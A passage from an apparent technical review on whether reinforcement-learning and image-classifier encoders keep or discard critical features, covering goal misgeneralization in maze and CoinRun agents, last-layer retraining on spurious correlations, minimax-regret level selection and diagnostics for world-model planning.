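In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) gave convolutional encoders random weights, froze them and trained only the layers on top to play Pong. With one method of initializing the final policy layer, 4 of 16 encoders supported learning. With another, 4 of 15 did. No encoder succeeded with both, so 8 of the 15 encoders tested with both methods supported learning with one of them. A researcher who had tried only one method would have rejected about three-quarters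 of the encoders, including four that worked with the other.

Norton's encoders were untrained, so failure may be much rarer with trained ones. In the Pong experiment of Hüyük and colleagues, new heads on the three encoders whose input included the game recovered almost everything. The maze results are more doubtful, because HideDoor's new heads did so much worse than Blind's on the same images. Training several new heads from different initial weights and keeping the best would reduce the risk of failure.

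*ReRead* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar limit for robot policies that learn from demonstrations. It divides the error in a robot's actions into a part due to missing information and a part due to poor use of the available information, and it trains a new network to correct the actions using the policy's stored internal features. On held-out demonstrations of 11 difficult tasks, the corrections removed 92.45% of the squared error. Missing information can therefore account for at most about 7.55% of it, and a better correction network could only lower that limit.

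For the same reason, a low estimate of recognition regret is more informative than a high one, as long as the reference agent has learned well. NoCounter's 0.001 is strong evidence that its encoder kept enough information, because the head could not have succeeded without it. HideDoor's 0.607 is only an upper limit on the regret due to the encoder, because a better head might lower it.

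## Maze agents that look for yellow instead of a line

The filters in the maze and Pong experiments fixed in advance which features an agent could use. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used no filters, so the choice of cue came from training itself. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random position in a maze. In training, going to the yellow object and going to the line earned the same reward. They then tested the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. (The count leaves out trials in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.)

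### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent in a new environment earns little reward because it competently pursues something other than the intended goal. They distinguish this from cases where the agent no longer does anything sensible, for example because it gets stuck in a corner. In another of their experiments, agents learned to play the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the right end.

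"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" formally defines misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of an agent's path: either the agent was maximising some reward function, or it was following a policy with no goal. If the first explanation makes the path more probable and the agent still earns little reward, the agent has misgeneralized. In a grid world small enough to calculate both probabilities, an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck after starting from a new position had a probability of 0.07.

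The training reward never favoured lines over yellow objects or the reverse, so whether the yellow gem is the wrong goal depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer wanted lines, shape is the critical feature and colour is spurious.

### A smaller maze

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in the original test. The software shrank each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent received it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They therefore consider the original result relatively weak.

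But the flaw cannot explain the whole preference. Even if the line was invisible in half of the 102 trials and the agent took the gem in all of those, it must have taken the gem in 78% of the rest to reach 89% overall.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version of the game. Every maze was 5 × 5 with no dead ends, so neither object could block the way to the other. The lines and gems had pure colours, and touching either object ended the episode. Training an agent took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes.

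Each agent ran through 1,000 new mazes. Capability was measured as the average number of steps before the agent reached an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for random movement. Preference was measured as the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes runs into the other by accident. This happened in about 20% of mazes when the yellow line was paired with an invisible object, so a score of 80% counts as a full preference.

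### Red, green and blue lines

In the first large experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then gave each agent a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, although several had no preference and still moved competently. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents became much less competent.

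If the agents had simply preferred colour to shape, changing the line from red to green should have made no difference, because neither is yellow. The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how images encode colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a high value in both the red and green channels. Against a black background, the channels contain the following:

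| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Blue line | Nothing | Nothing | Line |

In training, either the red or the green channel is enough to find the goal. If an agent's encoder uses only the green channel, a red line is invisible to it, so the agent goes to the yellow gem and appears to prefer colour. But a green line looks exactly like the training goal in that channel, so the same agent may go to the green line and appear to prefer shape. An encoder that uses only the red channel produces the opposite pattern. Both encoders allow a perfect training score, so the initial weights and the training mazes determine which one an agent learns.

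The green-channel agent still needs some information about shape. A yellow gem is as bright as a green line in the green channel, so an agent whose encoder registered only brightness could not distinguish the two. If the agent reliably goes to the line, its encoder must have kept something that differs between lines and gems, even if only the number of bright pixels.

### Black backgrounds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textured backgrounds were why red and green lines had produced such different results. The textures are not equally bright in all three color channels, and a yellow line can show up as a dark mark in the blue channel. When they trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, the two results became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both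 channels.

If the channel explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red line should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, because both choices follow from relying on the green channel. In a regression across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). With 1,000 mazes per agent, the standard error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so sampling error explains little of the remaining 44%.

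Shape may explain part of the remainder. Agent-8894 (named for its training seed) preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. The gem is as bright as the red line in the red channel and also appears in the green channel, so colour alone is unlikely to explain why the agent preferred the red line to the gem.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the channel explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the goal. They expected no misgeneralization, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, a result they do not explain.

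Some of these agents may have treated green as an obstacle. In related tests, agents reached the red line before a green or blue line more than 80% of the time. If they had merely ignored the other line, they would have touched it first by accident more often. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have treated the green and blue lines as walls. Since yellow contains green, the same response could have steered some agents away from the yellow line.

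### Differences between random seeds

These results are an example of underspecified training, and the differences between seeds resemble those that D'Amour and colleagues found in other kinds of model. Most of the 100 agents on textured backgrounds behaved alike in the test with a red line, but the same agents differed from one another in the test with a green line. A researcher who ran only the first test might have concluded that this kind of training reliably produces a preference for colour. Agreement between seeds in one test is therefore weak evidence that the agents rely on the same features.

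To look for rarer differences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Two agents did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were red, green or blue. Only Agent-439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. If these agents had generally favoured the training colour over the training shape, many more would have gone to the white gem.

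Ramanauskas and Şimşek estimate that about 1 in 500 agents is such an outlier. A single case among 512 agents is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90, at 95% confidence. They also searched many measurements for anything unusual, so they were likely to find something. But each preference was measured over 1,000 mazes, so the strong ones are unlikely to be due to chance in testing. A designer who trained ten agents would have only about a 2% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1 agent in 500.

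### Mazes in which shape matters more

Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually guided agents more strongly than colour. They trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, and then retrained copies on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

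How strongly agents favoured colour over shape depended on the goal. The agent trained on a red cross favoured crosses over red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond favoured red objects. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence of any feature. Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second.

The preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. But they trained only one agent per sequence of goals, so they could not measure how much an agent's preferences would change with a new seed. They also used a single network design. Their red, green and blue objects each appeared in only one channel, so their experiments lacked the ambiguity between channels that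 a yellow goal creates.

### Missing or ignored?

An agent's choices can show that its encoder kept information about shape, but not that it dropped it. An agent that reliably chooses a line over a gem of the same colour must have some information that distinguishes them. When an agent chooses a yellow gem over a red line, its encoder may have dropped shape, or its head may give more weight to colour. Another possibility is that the encoder kept the shape of yellow objects but dropped red objects altogether.

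The CoinRun agents show that a network can learn more than is visible in its behaviour. These agents had a policy head, or actor, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 cases. If the actor and critic shared an encoder, as is common in such agents, the encoder passed on information about the wall that was not visible in the agent's behaviour.

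Head retraining, the procedure that Hüyük and colleagues used on the coloured doors, could settle the question for the yellow-line agents. The new head would have to learn to go to lines in mazes where the line and the gem are the same colour. If the line were red and the gem yellow, the head could succeed by learning to go to red, without any information about shape.

Suppose reaching the line earns 1, reaching the gem earns 0, and either ends the episode. A head that cannot tell them apart would earn about 0.5 on average, so an encoder that had dropped shape would have a recognition regret of about 0.5. A yellow line and a yellow gem would test whether the encoder kept the shape of yellow objects, and a red pair would test the same for red. As with the doors, a success would be more informative than a failure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested only behaviour, so their results do not establish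 how many of the encoders were under-specific.

### Choosing training levels by regret

A designer who knows which two cues are confounded can add training levels that separate them. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in the test. Finding suitable levels is harder when the designer does not know which wrong goal an agent might learn.

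Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose choosing levels by the agent's regret. They call the wrong goal a "proxy goal", and a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the true goal. If the designer rewards lines, a maze with a red line and a yellow gem is distinguishing.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in the other 99%, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may stop at this policy. The policy can then lose far more in a deployment where most levels are distinguishing. The paper's first theorem proves that such a policy exists whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the training error ε.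 The theorem does not establish how often training will find such a policy.

The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret:

minimise over π: max over Λ of G(π, Λ)

Here π is the agent's whole policy, Λ is a distribution over levels and G is the policy's average regret under that distribution. In practice, an algorithm called the adversary selects levels in which the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores lines, the adversary should select mazes in which ignoring them gives it high regret.

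By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the best on this objective has an average regret of at most ε under any distribution over the same levels. A policy that observes the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in its worst level, and its average over any mixture of levels cannot be higher. Recognition regret is part of the total, so it is also at most ε. The objective would therefore exclude a harmful under-specific encoder without anyone having to diagnose it.

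Existing algorithms only approximate this objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested them in three grid worlds:

- In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze, so the proxy goal is to go to the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to go to the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and the proxy goal is to collect as many keys as possible.

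The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with additional runs at 0% and 100%. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed a share of about 10% to avoid misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. The strongest method made new levels by editing old ones and used a solver to calculate the best possible return. It avoided misgeneralization in all three grid worlds at every share tested above zero, down to 0.001%.

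Most real tasks have no such solver. A more practical way to estimate regret is to use the highest return achieved in a level during training in place of the best possible return. In Keys and Chests, this estimate was unreliable because agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in distinguishing levels. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

The adversary is also limited to levels that the software can generate. When training started without distinguishing levels, the level-editing method succeeded only if its edits could create them. The original yellow-line training contained no gems or red lines, so choosing among its levels by regret could not have separated colour from shape. The designer would have to add new colours and shapes to the level generator and decide which objects to reward. Agents in the grid worlds received grids of yes-or-no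 values instead of colour images, so the experiments do not test whether regret-based training would make an encoder extract shape from pixels.

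## Image classifiers and world models: is the information gone or only unused?

The yellow-line agents' behaviour alone could not show whether their encoders had discarded information about shape or their heads had ignored it. Researchers have measured this difference most directly in image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures. Like an image-based agent, a classifier has an encoder and a head. The encoder is every layer except the last, and the head is the last layer, which scores each label with a weighted sum of the encoder's features. Finding good weights for one layer is much easier than training a policy, so a poor result is less likely to come from a head that failed to learn.

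### Retraining only the last layer

Many of these experiments use Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell water birds from land birds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so the background is a spurious feature. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst.

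Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers as usual, then replaced the last layer with a new one trained on a small set of images in which every combination of class and spurious feature was equally common. They did the same with celebrity photographs (CelebA) and two text datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
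|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Groups that the comment mentions | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The encoders did not change, so they must already have contained most of the information the new heads needed. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem was how the old heads weighted the features. That makes these representations mainly over-specific. The new heads slightly lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds, from 98.1% to 94.2%. Training them also requires a balanced set of images, which a designer can assemble only after identifying the spurious feature.

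An image classifier learned the features that identify a bird even when the background matched the bird in every training image. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. On images of the same birds against plain grey, its accuracy rose to 94% without any retraining, close to the 95.5% of a classifier trained only on grey backgrounds.

These classifiers, however, started with weights from training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and those weights may already have supported the recognition of birds. Reinforcement learning agents often start from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks without ImageNet weights on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks used only the digit, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer still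 achieved high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck.

### How a critical feature survives

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) offer an explanation for both the successes and the exception in *Complexity Matters*. They trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. One group of positions determined the label through a complicated rule, and another group predicted it through a simpler rule that was right with probability λ. Separate sets of neurons learned the two rules. Retraining the last layer worked mainly by reducing the weights on the neurons that had learned the simpler, spurious rule.

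The spurious rule also slowed the learning of the critical one. Once the network makes the best possible use of the spurious rule, few errors remain to drive further learning. Qiu and colleagues calculate that this multiplies the training signal for the critical rule by

4λ(1 − λ)

The factor is 1 at λ = 0.5, where the spurious rule is no better than guessing. It falls to 0.36 at λ = 0.9, about 0.04 at λ = 0.99 and zero at λ = 1. With unlimited training data, the networks eventually learned the critical rule even at λ = 0.99. In a small network, though, the spurious rule may occupy so many neurons that too few remain for the critical one.

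A perfect cue is therefore a special case, because once the network has mastered it, training no longer pushes the encoder to learn the critical feature. With even 1% of exceptions, training still pushes it to some extent. The calculation does not cover what an encoder learns before the cue is mastered, which may explain why information about simple digits and clothes survived but information about cars and trucks did not. The coloured doors in the mazes and the yellow of the line were also perfect cues.

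### When a new last layer is not enough

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, showed that an imperfect cue can also damage the encoder if the critical feature is even less reliable. They analysed a simple linear network whose inputs are a critical feature with noise variance η_c² and a spurious feature with noise variance η_s². The combination that predicts the training labels best gives the critical feature a share

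α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

and the spurious feature the rest. If the critical feature's noise has twice the standard deviation of the other's, α is 0.2. Suppose the encoder outputs only this combination, as a single number. A new head can do no more than rescale it. Multiplying by 5 restores the critical feature to full strength, but it also raises the weight of the spurious feature from 0.8 to 4, and in the test environment the spurious feature is pure noise. The critical feature is still in the representation, but the head cannot separate it from the noise.

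Ye and colleagues tested this on images by changing some of the Waterbirds labels so that the type of bird disagreed with the label in up to 10% of training images, while the background disagreed in 5%. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was 95.0% with no changed labels and 87.6% with 10% changed. They define the groups by background alone, so their figures are not comparable with those in the table.

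The new head also learned from noisy labels, which could explain part of the drop. But a new head on the original ImageNet encoder, trained with equally noisy labels, did 5.5 percentage points better than one on the encoder trained for the task, so training had made the encoder worse for this purpose. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues freeze some features of the original encoder, chosen without using the labels, and train only the others. With a quarter of the features frozen, accuracy at 10% noise was 92.4%.

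Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, returned to the case of a perfect cue. Du combined each picture of an automobile, truck, cat or dog with one of two handwritten digits. In training, a 1 always appeared with an automobile or a cat, and the other digit always appeared with a truck or a dog. A network could therefore name every training picture correctly from the digit and whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal, without distinguishing automobiles from trucks or cats from dogs.

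In the test, any digit could appear with any picture. The network distinguished vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time but identified the correct class, out of four, only 49.24% of the time. This is about what we would expect if it used the picture only to tell vehicles from animals and relied on the digit for the rest. It classified 99% of dogs paired with a 1 as cats. Retraining the last layer raised four-class accuracy to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network trained on the pictures without digits.

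A new head recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Training had preserved the one distinction that the digit did not supply, but had partly lost the others. Du suggests that intermediate layers may have discarded the missing information. However, a single-layer head can only add up features, so a larger one might have recovered some of that information.

A result on texture and shape leaves the same uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as one object's shape with another's texture. Its decisions matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Either the encoder contained too little information about shape, or a single layer could not use it.

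### Dividing the added error between encoder and head

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, developed a systematic way to divide such losses. They train one network on clean images, in which the spurious cue does not help, and another on skewed images, in which it almost always matches the label. They then test both on clean images. Write er(encoder, head) for the error rate of a combination, and let the new head be one trained on clean images on top of the skewed encoder:

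Added error = er(skewed encoder, skewed head) − er(clean encoder, clean head)

Forgetting = er(skewed encoder, new head) − er(clean encoder, clean head)

Amplification = er(skewed encoder, skewed head) − er(skewed encoder, new head)

Forgetting and amplification add up to the added error. They correspond closely to the estimates of recognition and decision regret that Hüyük and colleagues obtained from three agents. The clean network corresponds to the reference agent, the skewed encoder with its new head to the refitted agent, and the skewed network to the original agent.

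Hüyük and colleagues trained the new head after the encoder was complete. Tsoy and Konstantinov instead train the old and new heads side by side. Two networks start with identical weights and repeat four steps:

1. The program draws a batch of images in a skewed and a clean version.
2. The first network updates all its weights on the skewed version.
3. The second network updates its weights on the clean version.
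4. The program copies the first network's encoder into the second, so that only the second network's head keeps what it learned from clean images.

The training of the two heads differs only in the images. Both receive the same amount of training with the same settings, and both adapt to the encoder's features as those features develop. Small changes in training can alter what a network learns, so a new head trained under other conditions might differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the cue.

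The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures of ten kinds of object. In CIFAR-10, the cue was a handwritten digit blended into the corner of each picture. The program replaced clean images with versions in which the cue matched the label, either 127 times in 128 (the "common" skew) or 15 times in 16 (the "rare" skew). Tsoy and Konstantinov trained four architectures starting from ImageNet weights, and also trained three of them from random weights.

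The table breaks down the added error for one of them, the convolutional network ResNet-18, with ImageNet weights and the common skew. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates and percentage shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

| Dataset | Error after clean training | Error after skewed training | Forgetting (encoder) | Amplification (head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with a strong digit | 4.3% | 25.3% | 5.0 points | 16.0 points |
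| Waterbirds | 2.1% | 18.2% | 5.3 points | 10.8 points |
| CelebA | 5.9% | 19.4% | 2.7 points | 10.8 points |

Under these conditions, a new head removed 67% to 88% of the added error in all four architectures. This is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that most of the loss is recoverable, but the encoder's share is not negligible. Forgetting alone would raise ResNet-18's error rate on Waterbirds from 2.1% to 7.4%.

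Forgetting rose from 5.3 to about 10 points when ResNet-18 was trained on Waterbirds from random weights instead of ImageNet weights. It rose because the added error was much larger, while the encoder's share of that error was almost unchanged, at 34% instead of 33%. The share doesn't reflect this increase, so the amount is more informative, as it is with regret.

### Where in the network the loss occurs

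Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks of layers, with the head as the last block, which let them move the boundary between encoder and head and measure forgetting again. When the new head consisted of the last two blocks instead of one, the encoder's share of the added error fell below 9% in every combination of dataset and architecture with ImageNet weights and the common skew.

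Most of the information that a single-layer head could not recover was therefore still available one block earlier. The fifth block had either discarded it or converted it into a form that one layer could not use. For an agent, recognition regret thus depends partly on which layers the researcher counts as the encoder, and a high value might mean only that the new head was attached too late in the network.

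One can also split the added error in the opposite order, by starting with the clean encoder and training a head for it on skewed images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this head accounted for 0.1% of the added error, compared with 76% in the first split. The shares were 0.4% and 67% on Waterbirds, and 6% and 80% on CelebA.

The two splits divide the same total, but one assigns most of it to the head and the other assigns almost all of it to the encoder. Both are correct, because changing either part removes most of the error. The skewed encoder makes the spurious cue easy to use, and the head trained with it relies on the cue. A head trained on skewed images does little harm if the encoder does not emphasise the cue. Amplification, like decision regret, measures how much a new head would help, but does not show that the head was the original cause.

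The parallel with regret has limits. Forgetting depends on the head that training produces, so it can be negative, unlike recognition regret. An agent's mistake also changes which states the agent visits next, whereas a classifier's mistake affects only one image.

### Frozen layers in a grid world

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) describes the nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning. Agents had to reach a goal in a grid of four small rooms. All trained from the same 40 starting states, but some took random actions for much longer than others and so learned from more varied experience. The agents scored about equally well in training, but those with more varied experience did better from 40 new starting states, even when the doorways were in new places.

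To find out why, Weltevrede and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer of each network. They replaced the later layers with a single new layer and trained it only on the narrow range of states that a successful agent visits. Each agent regained its original performance, in training and on new starting states. Since the new layers all learned from the same kind of narrow data, the difference between the agents must have come from the frozen layers.

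When the researchers froze only the convolutional layers and retrained everything above them, the agents recovered less well. The narrow data were not enough for a new fully connected layer to relearn the useful features. The information needed was still available, because the original layer had computed those features from the same convolutional output.

The experiment averaged over 100 random seeds, but it does not establish that the weaker encoders were under-specific. They may have kept the necessary information in a form that a head could not learn to use from narrow data. Establishing under-specificity would require training the new heads on the test states, as in the mazes with grey doors.

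### Finding the loss in a world model

Some agents plan with a world model, which predicts the outcome of a sequence of actions, instead of using a policy head. An encoder turns the current image into a representation, and a predictor estimates the representation that the actions would lead to. A planner proposes many sequences and favours those whose predicted endpoint is closest to the representation of a goal image. A bad choice can come from the encoder, the predictor or the planner.

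Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, devised a matched-candidate test to separate the encoder's part from the predictor's. They took 64 starting states for each of four simulated tasks and 300 candidate action sequences for each start. They carried out every sequence in the simulator and recorded three quantities:

- P is the distance between the predicted endpoint and the goal, both as representations.
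- E is the distance between the encoded image of the real endpoint and the goal, again as representations.
- q is the physical error, such as how far an object ended up from its target.

A planner only needs to rank the candidates correctly, so Min and colleagues calculated the rank correlation of P and of E with q, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Because P and E score the same candidates, any difference between them must come from the difference between predicting an outcome and encoding the real one. The results below are for LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder and predictor together.

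| Task | Physical error measured by | Correlation using predicted outcomes (P) | Correlation using real outcomes (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Joint angles of an arm | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| PushT | Position and angle of a pushed object | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| TwoRoom | Position of the agent | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Cube | Position of a block | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher, the encoder preserves nearly everything needed to rank the outcomes, and prediction loses about half of it. On PushT, prediction also causes much of the loss, but 0.631 is well below 1, so the representation or the planner's distance measure must also cause some of it. On TwoRoom, most of the shortfall remains even with real outcomes.

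The errors greatly affect which candidates the planner prefers. The 30 best candidates according to P and the 30 best according to E shared an average of 2.6 to 4.1 members, depending on the task, compared with 3 expected if both sets were picked at random.

A gap between P and E may reflect missing input rather than a badly trained predictor. In another world model, PLDM, the correlation for predicted outcomes on Reacher rose from 0.444 to 0.718 when the model received real earlier images as well as the current one, close to the 0.737 for real outcomes. A single image does not show how fast the arm is moving, so the predictor may have lacked information that no encoder could have extracted from that image.

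### The uninformative cost on Cube

On Cube, replacing predictions with real outcomes made no clear difference. Even with real outcomes, all five world models in the study had correlations between −0.052 and 0.033. Ties in physical error do not explain these near-zero correlations, because four of the models did no better on the starts where all 300 candidates had different errors.

This could mean that the encoders dropped the block's position, but the test cannot establish that. The distance between two representations combines all their numbers, so if only a few of them depend on the block, differences elsewhere in the image could outweigh a difference in its position. Min and colleagues attribute a low correlation for E to either the representation or the goal distance, without choosing between them. Training a head to estimate the block's position from the representation could help decide.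 Success would show that the information was present but that the planner's distance did not reflect it.

### Accurate predictions and poor choices

The size of the prediction error does not reveal how much it harms planning. For one starting state, let p_j be the predicted endpoint of candidate j and z_j its real endpoint, both as representations. Min and colleagues split the average squared error exactly into two parts:

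average of ‖p_j − z_j‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)‖²

Here p̄ and z̄ are the averages over all candidates. The first part is the error shared by every candidate, and the second is the error in how candidates differ from one another. With LeWorldModel, the shared error made up 68% to 89% of the total error on the four tasks at the horizon used in training.

The larger part of the error is not always the more harmful one. Min and colleagues tested the four other world models on 256 new starts per task, using the real outcomes to correct one part of the error at a time. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting the differences between candidates improved the ranking and choice of candidates more than correcting the common part did. The reverse happened on PushT and Reacher when the researchers executed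 the average of the best candidates chosen with LeWorldModel, where correcting the common part was more useful.

Prediction is known to lose the ordering, but there is not yet a reliable fix. One change to the training objective reduced the error in candidate differences on Reacher by 8%, but the success rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, a drop within the margin of error.

### An encoder that makes prediction easy

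Prediction error is especially misleading when the encoder can change to reduce it. LeWorldModel learns by making its predicted representations match the encoded ones. An encoder could do this by giving every image the same representation, which would make every prediction correct but alias all the states. To prevent this collapse, the training objective includes a regularizer, an extra term that keeps the representations spread out.

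Min and colleagues report that, without the regularizer, prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002, but success fell on every task.

| Task | Success with the regularizer | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube | 74% | 48% |

Most of these figures come from a single set of 50 episodes, so they are approximate, but the drop on PushT is far too large to be due to chance. The fall in success is the evidence that the encoder lost something the planner needed. The tiny prediction error alone would not prove a collapse, because an encoder that divided all its outputs by 100 would cut the squared error by a factor of 10,000 without losing any information or changing how the planner ranks the candidates.

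Even so, the collapsed model succeeded in almost half of the Cube episodes. Many of these episodes evidently require little information about the state, so the normal model's 74% success rate is only weak evidence that its encoder tracks the block.

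## Mutual-information objectives that merge states needing different actions

LeWorldModel's encoder learns without reward, by making the next representation easy to predict. Many agents train their encoders on an auxiliary objective of this kind, either before reward training or alongside it, because learning from images by reward alone can be very slow. Rakelly and colleagues examined three popular objectives and found that only one guarantees that the encoder keeps what the agent needs. The other two allow the encoder to merge states that need different actions. An agent with such an encoder can fail even if no cue changes after training, because its representation already lacks the critical feature in the training environment.

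### Mutual information

All three objectives measure information in bits. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about a quantity X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y, and mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | W) = H(X | W) − H(X | W, Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X when W is already known.

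### A good policy that Q-learning misses

Even when a representation is sufficient, standard training may fail to find the best head. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(z, a) for each representation and action. After each step it moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(z′, a′), where r is the reward, z′ is the next representation and the maximum is over the next action a′.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor between two rooms. Going left leads to a room with a chest worth 10. Going right earns a coin worth 1 and leads to a room with a chest worth 2. The best action in both rooms is to open the chest, so an encoder can merge the rooms and still support the best policy, which is to go left and open the chest. With γ = 0.9, this policy has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while going right and opening the chest has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

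If the agent visits both rooms equally often, Q-learning estimates that opening a chest is worth 6. Going left then seems worth 5.4 and going right 6.4. Both estimates use the same chest value, so going right looks better by 1 however often the agent visits each room.

Rakelly and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition. A representation is Q*-sufficient if any two states that share it have the same optimal action value for every action:

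z(s₁) = z(s₂) implies Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for all a

The rooms fail this test because opening the chest is worth 10 in one and 2 in the other. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman restate their earlier theorem that Q-learning finds an optimal policy if the merged states have the same value for every action. If the states share only the best action, Q-learning can learn a worse policy. Methods that search over whole policies may still succeed, since they would compare 9 with 2.8 directly.

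Merging states can make learning fail even when their action values are almost equal. Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives an example with a chain of three states, where the learning algorithm R-Max makes an unlimited number of mistakes even though a near-optimal policy exists.

### Three objectives

Write Z for the current representation, A for the action and Z′ for the representation at a later step.

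- Forward information, I(Z′; Z, A), is how much the current representation and action reveal about the next representation.
- State-only transition information, I(Z′; Z), leaves out the action.
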